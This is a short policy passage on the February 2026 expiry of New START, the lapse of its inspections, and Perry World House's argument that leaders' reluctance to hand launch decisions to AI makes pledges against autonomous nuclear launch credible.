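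The New START limits on American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. The treaty's on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In May 2026, Russia's delegate said his country had put forward "post-New START" initiatives (Belousov, 2026, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). The United States and Russia currently do not inspect each other's long-range missiles, so there are no inspections to which a check on launch software could be added.

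Perry World House thinks that governments may find it easier to agree on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now would stay relevant for years, and that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself. This is probably because few leaders want to give up the decision. Their reluctance is a better reason to believe the pledge than anything they could show an inspector. It is weakest in leaders who expect an enemy's first strike to kill everyone with the authority to retaliate, as Soviet leaders feared when they built Perimeter.
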